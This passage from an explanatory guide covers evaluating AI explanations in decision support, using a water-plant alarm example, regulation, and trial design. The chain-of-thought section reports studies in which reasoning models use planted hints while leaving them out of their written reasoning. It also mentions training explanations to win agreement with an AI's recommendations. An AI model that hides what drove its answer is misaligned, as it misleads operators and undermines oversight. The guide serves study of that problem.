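A designer can reduce these drawbacks by prompting only where a check is worth making. At the water plant, that would be when the system recommends carrying on, or when an alarm shows signs of a bad reading. The prompt should also point to something the operator can check. For example, the question "Did vibration rise gradually or jump?" could appear next to the chart of the last 15 minutes. Answering it takes a few seconds and could change the decision, whereas "Are you sure?" invites a reflex click. No experiment described here has tested such targeted prompts, so the plant would need to measure how many errors they help operators catch and how many correct recommendations they lead operators to reject.

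### What the law requires

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software for clinicians from US medical device regulation. One condition is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, however good its explanations are.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explained the condition in guidance from September 2022. It asked developers to describe in plain language what data the software uses, how its method works, and how well it performed in testing. It also said the software should flag missing or unusual patient information. The FDA doubted that clinicians have time to review a recommendation independently when a decision is urgent. It replaced this guidance with a revised version in January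 2026.

The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of systems, which it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires suppliers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output.

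The Act lists AI systems that serve as safety components in a water supply as high-risk, so the pump system could fall under both articles. Neither article sets a minimum share of wrong recommendations that operators must catch. A supplier could provide every document and override button the Act mentions, and operators could still miss most errors, as did the people in Irons and colleagues' experiment who had only the model's explanation.

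Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, rather than to the operator. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly harms that person. The organisation has to explain the AI's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. A refused loan applicant could use this right, but the article excludes systems for critical infrastructure, so it wouldn't cover the pump alarms. The applicant's explanation also comes after the decision, so it can't replace one that helps the loan officer catch a mistake beforehand.

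The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, to December 2027 at the latest for systems on the high-risk list and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Suppliers should check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date that applies to their system.

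## Use a language model to write the explanation

A language model can explain any recommendation in seconds, in whatever format the designer asks for. At the water plant, one model could give an operator a short headline during an alarm, a trainee a paragraph on bearing wear, and the engineers who review the shift a list of evidence for and against a fault.

The model can also write an equally convincing explanation for a wrong recommendation, as Theta did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

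The designer can check more of the explanation if the language model only writes it and doesn't also make the recommendation. The plant's system uses past alarms to estimate the chance of a fault. If a language model puts that estimate into words, an engineer can compare the text with the system's numbers. In other systems, the language model also makes the recommendation, so there is no separate calculation to compare the text with, and the text may not describe what produced the recommendation.

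### Models often use a hint without mentioning it

Reasoning models write out their working, or chain of thought, before they answer. In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests of whether this working is faithful. Researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. They confirmed that the models used the hints, then counted how often the hints appeared in the working.

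Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, researchers rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, the question is which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint.

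An omission like this could mislead an operator at the water plant. Suppose a language model reads the alarm data and a note from the previous shift that the pump "probably needs to come off". It recommends a shutdown and cites only the high vibration and temperature. An operator who has also read the note will think that the previous shift and the model reached the same conclusion independently, when the model may have just followed the note.

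Researchers disagree about how much these tests prove. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a written explanation is always incomplete, because a model does many calculations in parallel and text can describe only some of them. An explanation that omits a hint may therefore be otherwise accurate. The 2026 version of the paper reports that models mentioned hints far more often when they had more room to write, up to 90% of the time in some settings. An incomplete explanation can still mislead an operator if it omits the fact that decided the recommendation.

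*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows that the percentages also change with the software used to judge whether a model has acknowledged the hint. A vendor's claim that a model is "39% faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor also names the test and the judging software.

Anthropic notes that the hints were contrived and that the questions were too easy to require written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on one. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that written reasoning was less faithful on harder questions, but there may be hard questions that written reasoning doesn't help a model answer.

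### Testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour

A different test is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model recommends shutting down a pump "because vibration and temperature are both high", a reader would expect it to recommend keeping the pump running if the temperature were normal. If the model still recommends a shutdown, the explanation was misleading.

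Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted how it would answer for a patient who differed in one or two details, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

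NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) measures how much an explanation improves predictions of a model's behaviour, as a share of the improvement possible. If the predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the NSG would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide. A model's own explanation also improved predictions of its behaviour more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is a reason not to have a second model explain the first one's recommendations.

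However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

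Designers can use the same idea before installing a system. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built software that edits a prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often a behaviour still occurs. It needs many responses because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. At the water plant, engineers could rerun old alarms with the temperature set to normal, or with the previous shift's note removed, and compare the results with the model's explanations.

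Karvonen and colleagues also gave an AI agent tools that read a model's internal activity, but it predicted the effects of the edits no better than an agent that had only read the conversation. Training a model to predict how edits would change its own behaviour worked better, and the improvement carried over to planted hints, which had not been part of the training. Training models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour, the kind an operator would read, gave weaker and mixed results.

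### Error verifiability

An explanation can describe the model perfectly and still not help an operator notice that the recommendation is wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called error verifiability, which is the degree to which a justification lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

Readers first judge an answer without its justification. The answer can be right or wrong, and the reader can accept or reject it, which gives four cases. For each case, Zhu and colleagues measure how often readers judge correctly after seeing the justification. The last column shows the results for DeepSeek-V3, a large model, on a test of school maths problems.

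| Answer | Verdict without the justification | What the justification should do | Correct verdicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | Expose the error | 7.3% |
| Wrong | Rejected | Leave the verdict unchanged | 26.3% |
| Right | Rejected | Show that the answer is right | 95.0% |
| Right | Accepted | Leave the verdict unchanged | 99.1% |

The balanced score is the average of the four:

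(0.073 + 0.263 + 0.950 + 0.991) / 4 = 0.569

A reader who accepts every answer scores 0, 0, 1 and 1 on the balanced cases, for an average of 0.5. Without balancing, the same reader would be right 95.9% of the time, because DeepSeek-V3 answered 95.9% of the problems correctly. Balancing the cases keeps the model's accuracy from hiding the reader's failure to catch errors.

The second row of the table is the most worrying. These readers had rejected a wrong answer on their own, but accepted it nearly three-quarters of the time after reading the justification. The procedure may explain part of this change, because the readers were language models that could reason step by step when they saw only the answer but had to reply at once when they saw the justification.

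### Better models, but no easier to check

Zhu and colleagues followed a small model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and finally train it to produce answers that people or other models prefer. The table shows Tulu 3.1's results on the school maths problems.

| Stage | Accuracy | Balanced score | Caught, of wrong answers accepted without a justification |
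|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 32% | 0.737 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 66% | 0.854 | 72% |
| Trained on preferences | 82% | 0.823 | 60% |
| Final version | 88% | 0.839 | 66% |

The score rose with the first round of fine-tuning. Later training raised accuracy by another 22 points but did not raise the score, and readers caught fewer of the wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made every answer more fluent, including the wrong ones, which removed signs of error. On their other tests, the score levelled off or rose slightly in the later stages.

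Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores, again because readers missed more of their errors. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which had the best score on a harder maths test while answering 90% of the problems correctly. The stronger models' remaining errors were probably also harder to spot. A model that is 95.9% accurate makes only about eight mistakes in 200 questions, so the figures for its wrong answers are likely to be imprecise.

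A stronger model's low score is no reason to install a weaker model instead. OLMo 2, a small model, scored 0.760 on the school maths problems but got about 25 of every 100 wrong. At the rates Zhu and colleagues measured, the reader would miss between 7 and 13 of those errors, compared with three or four for DeepSeek-V3. The score measures how much protection the reader's check adds, which is very little for the stronger model. It also gives the four cases equal weight, whereas the plant would have to weight them by how often they occur and how serious each mistake is.

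### Rewording didn't help, but outside information did

Zhu and colleagues tried to raise the score by having a model rewrite its justifications while keeping the answers the same. Numbered steps, more formal wording and shorter text all lowered the score on the school maths problems, by up to 0.08, and had mixed effects elsewhere. They also rewrote the justifications the model was least confident about to sound uncertain. This helped little, and rewriting every justification that way usually worked as well. The models' confidence was often a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

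Two methods that added information did better. For maths, the model compared its solution with several alternatives and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. This didn't reliably help with factual questions, probably because a model that is wrong about a fact has no calculation to recheck. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim in the justification, and the rewritten text included a visible note wherever a claim was wrong or couldn't be confirmed. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

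These gains are modest, and the measure is somewhat unstable. The paper reports scores of 0.839, 0.788 and 0.757 in different places for the final version of Tulu 3.1 on the same maths test. But each method helped in all six combinations of model and test that the researchers tried it on, which would be unlikely if the gains were only noise.

The water plant could apply the same principle by adding facts the system didn't use. A note from the maintenance log, such as "a technician replaced this bearing last week", gives the operator something to compare with the recommendation, which a better-written paragraph about the same two readings doesn't do.

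Most of this evidence is about how language models read justifications, because the readers in the main experiments were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To check whether these models were reasonable stand-ins for people, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of maths and English. Each student judged 16 answers to competition-level problems, eight with a justification and eight without. They had up to four minutes for each answer and could not use a calculator or scratch paper.

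The students were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, so it shows only that the justifications did not clearly help. Agreement between the students and the AI readers was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The students saw only the original justifications, so nobody has shown that the methods using outside information help people. Rewording failed, but it may still help people, since the interactive displays in Zhou and colleagues' experiment helped people find errors in maths solutions.

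### Training explanations on people's decisions

Zhu and colleagues improved explanations after a model had written them. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Shu, Guo and colleagues instead trained a model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short social-media post.

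The researchers began with 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-5.4 write an AI version of each. Language models then wrote two to six hints per post, each beginning "Look for". For a post by someone "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job, one hint might be to look for neatly balanced emotional contrasts. The hints contained no verdict, because the researchers worried that people would be swayed by the AI's answer if they saw it. They kept the hints short so people would read them.

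The training had three stages:

1. **Collect decisions.** Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 judgements with these hints. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.
2. **Train a simulator.** From these judgements, the researchers trained software to predict the chance that a person who reads a given post and hints will answer "AI". When two sets of hints for the same post had led to different results, the simulator was usually able to pick the more helpful set.
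3. **Reward helpful hints.** A language model, Qwen 3.6, wrote eight sets of hints for each new post. The simulator estimated how likely each set was to lead a person to the right answer, and the training made the model more likely to write hints like the best ones.

The last stage maximises this objective:

J = average of { log S(a = y | x, e) − β × D − γ × length of e }

Here x is the post, e is the set of hints, a is the person's decision and y is the truth. S is the simulator's estimate of the chance that the decision will be right. D measures how far the model's writing has moved from the original Qwen's. Penalising D discourages strange text that happens to score well with the simulator. The last term penalises long hints, and the constants β and γ set the strength of the two penalties.

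The logarithm makes the training concentrate on posts that fool most people. Raising the chance of a right decision from 10% to 20% adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.12.

Shu and colleagues then tested the hints on 678 new posts with 1,277 participants, who made 14,789 judgements. The percentages below are accuracy estimates that allow for differences between participants and between posts.

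| What participants saw | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Hints from the untrained model | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| The same, with examples of good and bad hints in the prompt | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| Hints trained on people's preferences | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Hints trained on the model's own accuracy | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
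| Hints trained on decisions by an AI stand-in | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| Hints trained on people's decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

Training on people's decisions beat the best alternative by 8.6 points, mostly by helping people recognise the AI posts. The other hints tended to point out signs of human writing, such as slang and emotion, even when an AI had written the post.

The method also worked on a second task, in which people read a short speech from the US Congress and judged whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. They were right 61.7% of the time with hints from the trained model, 51.2% with hints from an untrained model that had seen examples, and 50.7% with the speech alone.

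### Why people's preferences were a poor guide

Shu and colleagues also trained a model on people's preferences, using 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations. People preferred the new explanations to the original ones 62.2% of the time, but those who used the new explanations were right only 54.0% of the time.

For some AI-written posts, people chose between two sets of hints, one pointing towards an AI author and the other towards a human one. They preferred the correct set 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance. Length had a clearer effect, and they chose the longer set 58.7% of the time when it had over 50 more words. People who can't recognise an AI's writing also can't tell which hints would help them do so. Their decisions about who wrote each post are more useful for training than their preferences between hints, because researchers can check each decision against the true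 author.

Replacing people with an AI failed for a different reason. With the original hints, the AI was right 76.4% of the time, while real people were right 51.3% of the time. A simulator that learns from the AI's answers therefore can't learn which hints confuse people. Companies should consider this before using an AI to save four months of data collection.

### A hint can work as a hidden recommendation

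The trained hints contained no verdict but often implied one. GPT-5.4 classified 81.4% of the trained hints for AI-written posts as pointing towards an AI author. People seem to follow such cues in either direction. In the first round of data, participants identified 65.3% of AI-written posts correctly when the hints pointed towards an AI, but only 37.3% when the hints pointed towards a human. Some of that gap may come from the posts themselves, since those that received misleading hints probably looked more human to begin with.

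An implied recommendation may be harder to resist than a stated one. An operator who reads "shut down: 70% chance of a fault" knows what the system recommends and can disagree with it. But a hint such as "look for a steady rise in vibration" may leave the operator feeling that the conclusion is their own, even if the system chose that hint over "look for a sudden jump". These hints can all favor the same conclusion, whereas Miller's evaluative AI sets out evidence for and against each option.

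Leaving out the verdict also reduced accuracy. The model trained on its own accuracy answered correctly for 85.6% of the posts, but no group of participants saw its answers. Anyone who followed them would have scored more than 20 points higher than people with the best hints. Hints without a verdict make more sense where the person must judge independently or has information that the system lacks.

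Nobody has tested the method on experts. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and people without help perform at chance on both tasks, so there was a lot of room to improve. An experienced operator who already catches most faults has less to gain and may react to hints differently. The groups also ranged from 38 to 350 people, and not all of them took part at the same time.

The simulator overestimated how well people would do with the hints trained to score well on it. It predicted that they would be right 71.2% of the time, but they were right 63.7% of the time. Its prediction for the hints trained on the AI stand-in's decisions matched the result. Optimising against an imperfect measure typically causes this problem, because some of the apparent gain comes from exploiting the measure's errors. The designer therefore has to test the final explanations on real people, as Shu and colleagues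 did.

The water plant would struggle to collect enough data. Shu and colleagues used more than 20,000 decisions, and the plant has only 1,000 alarms on record. The plant would also need to change the reward, which counted every mistake equally, to reflect how serious each kind of mistake is for it.

The training also depends on correct records. If the plant's log lists uninspected pumps as sound, the training will reward hints that persuade operators to leave faulty pumps running. A vendor who wants operators to accept more recommendations could also change the training objective from "decides correctly" to "accepts the recommendation", and the resulting hints might look just as helpful. Shu and colleagues cite work by Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) that selects explanations to encourage agreement with an AI's recommendations. A buyer should therefore ask what the training rewarded and whether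 the explanations help operators reject more of the wrong recommendations.

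## Test the explanation with operators

The results of earlier experiments conflict too often for a designer to choose a format from them, so the plant has to test the candidate formats on the operators who will use them. How much the test reveals depends mostly on decisions the designer has to make before it starts.

### Planning the trial

The first step is to write down the decision and the loss from each kind of error. At the water plant, the operator either shuts the pump down or keeps it running. A missed fault counts as a loss of 10 units and a needless shutdown as a loss of 1. The trial can then score operators' decisions by these losses. It should not score only whether operators understand the system better, because understanding alone does not protect the pump.

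The designer should then choose operators who answer pump alarms and have them work with their usual screens and under their usual time pressure. The test cases should come from past alarms where an inspection settled whether the pump was faulty.

The cases also need to include enough wrong recommendations to measure how often operators accept them. The plant's system is wrong in 14% of alarms, so 100 ordinary alarms would contain only 14 wrong recommendations. If operators accept half of all wrong advice, a trial with ten wrong recommendations measures that rate to within about 31 percentage points, and one with 30 to within about 18. Researchers therefore often oversample errors. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used a system that was right on 86% of hotel reviews, but picked the reviews so that it was wrong on half of those participants saw.

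When real errors are too rare, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests planting known errors in cases that are otherwise verified, much as nuclear reactor crews train on simulated emergencies. But planted errors may be too easy to catch. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes an automated checker for software that turns questions into database queries. The checker blocked at least 70% of each kind of planted error, but only 43.7% of the software's own wrong answers. People may not show the same gap, but designers who have real past errors should use those first.

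Next, the designer randomly assigns operators to receive either the explanation or AI-only support. A third group could get a dummy explanation, since random highlighting produced much of the gain in one of the experiments that Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed. A plant with few operators can have each of them work under both conditions, in random order and on different alarms, but practice under the first condition may affect performance under the second.

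Before collecting any data, the designer should write down the main measure, the number of operators, the rules for excluding them, and how large a difference would change the choice of format. A trial with five independent measures has a 23% chance of producing at least one "significant" result even if the explanation does nothing. Guo and colleagues add that the analysis usually has to allow for the order of the cases and for differences between individuals.

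During the trial, the software records each action and the time it took, and operators rate their workload afterwards. Asking operators whether they agree with the system does not replace recording what they do. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They agreed much less with the planted errors than with the correct outputs. Yet they revised their own ratings after 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct outputs, so the AI influenced them far less selectively than their stated agreement suggested.

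### Acceptance, switching and sensitivity

The basic measures are again H and F, the shares of right and wrong recommendations that operators accept. Schemmer and colleagues point out a weakness in both measures, which count advice as accepted even when it didn't change the operator's decision, for example when the operator would have shut the pump down anyway.

To separate the two, researchers have people decide first, then show the advice and let them change their minds. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the switch fraction, which is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. That counts switches to wrong advice as well as to right advice, so Schemmer and colleagues split it into two measures:

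Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = right decisions kept / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Low relative AI reliance indicates underreliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates overreliance, as *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) explains.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that had influenced the system raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

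People without highlighting switched to 28.1% of the wrong advice that contradicted them and 29.6% of the right advice. These similar rates suggest that they were reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 71.9% of wrong advice that people rejected as a sign that they could recognise it. People with highlighting switched to 30.5% of the wrong advice and 38.9% of the right advice, so they may have had a slight ability to tell the two apart.

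A study that reports only one of these measures can hide a trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with similar examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature attribution, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

Asking operators to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also changes the task. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that many real decisions don't include this separate first step, and that people may stick to an answer they have already given. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people were strongly reluctant to switch across ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their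 own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Operators at the water plant see the alarm and the recommendation together, so the designer could use a decide-first trial to diagnose a problem and a trial that shows both together to measure the final effect.

Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well operators tell right advice from wrong, is z(H) − z(F), as before. The formula gives no finite value if operators accept all or none of the right advice, or all or none of the wrong advice, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add half a case to each count of acceptances and one case to each total, so 0 of 30 becomes 0.5 of 31.

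Researchers can also calculate sensitivity from switches alone, as *Beyond AI advice* does. This usually gives a different number, so a designer shouldn't compare a d′ from one kind of trial with a d′ from the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, concludes that little research has tested whether they are valid across fields.

### A trial of two formats for the pump alarm

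Suppose the plant tests two formats, A and B, with a different group of ten operators for each. Each operator judges seven right recommendations and three wrong ones, so each format is tested on 100 recommendations, 70 right and 30 wrong. Operators make a first decision about each alarm before they see the recommendation. In both groups, these first decisions are right for 50 of the 70 alarms with right recommendations and 24 of the 30 with wrong ones.

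| Measure | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (H) | 66 of 70 (94%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| Wrong advice accepted (F) | 20 of 30 (67%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Correct decisions | 76% | 82% |
| Relative AI reliance | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 10 of 24 (42%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.15 | 1.69 |

Format B looks better on most of these measures. The difference in accepting wrong advice is 40 points, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 63, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The six-point difference in correct decisions is much less certain, with an interval of about −5 to 17.

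Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 100 decisions as independent. A trusting operator tends to accept all ten recommendations. If decisions by the same operator had a correlation of 0.2, the 100 decisions would provide only about as much information as 36 independent ones.

The table also lacks a group that received the AI's recommendations without explanations. Suppose such a group accepts 64 of the 70 right recommendations and 18 of the 30 wrong ones. Its decisions are also correct 76% of the time, and its sensitivity is 1.11. Format A's only effect would then have been to make operators slightly more likely to accept recommendations.

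Accuracy can rise for the same reason. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with a system that is right 70% of the time. One reduces the share of recommendations people accept from 50% to 30%, and the other increases it to 90%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports something like the second case. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons, but their effect on how often people followed advice did not measurably depend on whether the advice was right (p = 0.39).

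### How costs and error rates change the choice

The plant's system is wrong 14% of the time, not 30%. If operators kept the same acceptance rates at work, their decisions would be correct 85.8% of the time with format A and 84.0% with format B. Format A does better whenever the system is right more than about 82% of the time, because operators using it reject less of the correct advice.

This table gives the costs per 1,000 alarms if the acceptance rates from the trial hold for both kinds of recommendation.

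| | Format A | Format B | Follow every recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 recommendations to shut down | 240 | 432 | 120 |
| 600 recommendations to carry on | 166 | 136 | 200 |
| Total | 406 | 568 | 320 |

Format B now costs the plant more than format A, although operators using it are better at telling right advice from wrong. Both formats cost more than always following the system. Nearly all of format B's extra cost comes from operators rejecting correct recommendations to shut down, at 10 units each. For recommendations to carry on, format B is the best of the three options. Following every shutdown recommendation and using format B for the rest would cost less than any of the three, at a total of 256.

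*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula for how suspicious a person should be. With no reward for right decisions beyond avoiding the costs, it becomes

β* = (chance the advice is right / chance it is wrong) × (cost of rejecting right advice / cost of accepting wrong advice)

The operator should reject a recommendation only if the evidence is more than β* times as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is right. For a recommendation to shut down, β* is (280/120) × (10/1), or about 23. For a recommendation to carry on, it is (580/20) × (1/10), or 2.9. Operators therefore need far stronger evidence to reject a recommendation to shut down than to reject one to carry on.

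Training could teach them this, but it wouldn't save much on shutdowns. Under the standard bell-curve model, operators with format B's sensitivity and the ideal threshold would incur a cost of about 111 units on the 400 shutdown recommendations, compared with 120 if they followed them all.

These calculations depend on operators behaving at work as they did in the trial, but people who see three wrong recommendations in ten are likely to become warier than people who see one in seven. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems and too little on less accurate ones. After choosing a format, the plant should check it again with wrong advice at its normal rate, even though that takes many more alarms. The trial report should also give separate acceptance rates for the two kinds of recommendation, because the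 calculation above had to assume these rates were equal.

### Why ratings and prediction tasks mislead

Asking people what they think of an explanation takes much less work than running such a trial. Another easy method is a proxy task, in which people use the explanation to predict what the system will do instead of making the decision themselves. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared both methods with real decisions.

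Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. The explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people were told the fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw the answers alone, and 18 had no AI.

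| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the similar-meal explanations in the proxy task, where they predicted the AI's answer, but the ingredient explanations in the real task, where they made the decision themselves. Results from the proxy task also didn't show that the two kinds would differ when the AI was wrong. In the real task, people trusted the ingredient explanations more, even though they were worse at catching the AI's errors with them. A designer who relied on either accuracy in the proxy task or ratings in the real task would have missed the advantage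 of the similar-meal explanations.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the cause is effort, because people have to study the explanation to do the proxy task but can make the real decision while barely looking at it. When 11 other people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. Thinking aloud is useful for finding confusing text, but it doesn't belong in the trial that measures decisions.

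People in the experiment were also right more often with explanations (74%) than with AI-only support (68%, p = 0.02). This result is weaker than it looks because the AI-only group had only 19 people, and the test appears to have treated all 2,016 answers from the 84 people as independent. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation did not have this problem, and Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

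Ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied on the AI were more likely to follow its advice, but the correlation was only 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. People who follow advice may also follow it at the wrong times. The experiments in Gaole He's thesis, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), suggest that explanations can give people an illusion of understanding, which leads them to rely on the system too much. People with this illusion would rate the explanation highly because it had misled them about how well they understood the system.

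Robert Hoffman and colleagues developed two of the best-known questionnaires for evaluating explanations. Researchers or designers use the goodness checklist to judge an explanation before a trial, answering yes or no to questions such as whether the explanation is detailed enough and whether it shows how reliable the software is. People who have used the system complete the satisfaction scale, rating their agreement with similar statements from 1 to 5.

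The checklist and the satisfaction scale are still useful for jobs that don't require evidence about decisions. A reviewer can use the checklist to notice that a draft explanation omits the system's accuracy, before operators spend a day testing it. Low satisfaction scores can reveal small type, unfamiliar terms or a format that operators will switch off. One statement on the scale is that the explanation helps the user know when to trust the software. If operators agree with this statement but their sensitivity is no better than with AI-only support, the explanation is giving them false reassurance.

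### Common faults and how they show in the data

| Fault | Sign in the results |
|---|---|
| No AI-only group | A large gain over people working alone, with nothing to show how much came from the recommendation |
| Too few wrong recommendations | One or two decisions would change the acceptance rate for wrong advice by ten points or more |
| Lay people in place of experts | Scores near chance without help, and a system that beats everyone |
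| A single short session | Accuracy or decision time still changing in the last group of cases |
| Excluded participants | Far fewer people analysed than recruited, or more exclusions from one group than another |

Small trials can also produce complementary performance by luck, so a single result slightly above the system's own accuracy proves little. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the odds for a person who can't tell right advice from wrong. If the system is right on seven of ten recommendations and the person accepts seven at random, the person will beat the system 18% of the time. If the system is right on 60 of 100 recommendations and the person accepts 95 at random, the chance is about 31%.

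Tests with lay participants favour explanations that make people follow the AI. In the hotel-review data that *Beyond AI advice* reanalysed, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time, so almost anything that makes such people follow the AI will improve their scores. The same explanation could make an experienced operator who already makes good decisions less accurate.

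In a single session, participants are still learning to read the display. Buçinca and colleagues' real task took ten minutes on average. In one of Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments, the detailed display had an advantage only in the last block of missions, so a shorter study would have missed it. Short sessions can also overstate an explanation's benefit, because operators may read it carefully on the first day and ignore it a month later. The plant can test for this by repeating a few cases after several weeks of use.

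Exclusions distort results most when they depend on how people used the explanation. Suppose two of the ten operators with format A accepted every recommendation, and the researchers dropped them for not paying attention. Acceptance of wrong advice would fall from 20 of 30 (67%) to 14 of 24 (58%), although format A had not changed, because the exclusion removed evidence of overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues used a safer rule by excluding people who failed common-sense questions unrelated to the explanations, such as what colour the sky is.

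### A checklist for published studies

1. Did participants make the real decision, or did they only rate the explanation or predict the system's output?
2. Do the participants do this kind of work, and did they have their usual information and time?
3. Did the researchers randomly assign some people to AI-only support?
4. How many wrong recommendations did each person see, and how many of them did people accept with and without the explanation?
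5. Would the result hold at the system's normal error rate and with your own costs?
6. Did the researchers choose the main measure and the exclusion rules before they saw the data?
7. Does the analysis allow for several decisions coming from the same person?
8. How much time did the explanation add, and did anyone measure its effect on the operator's other work?
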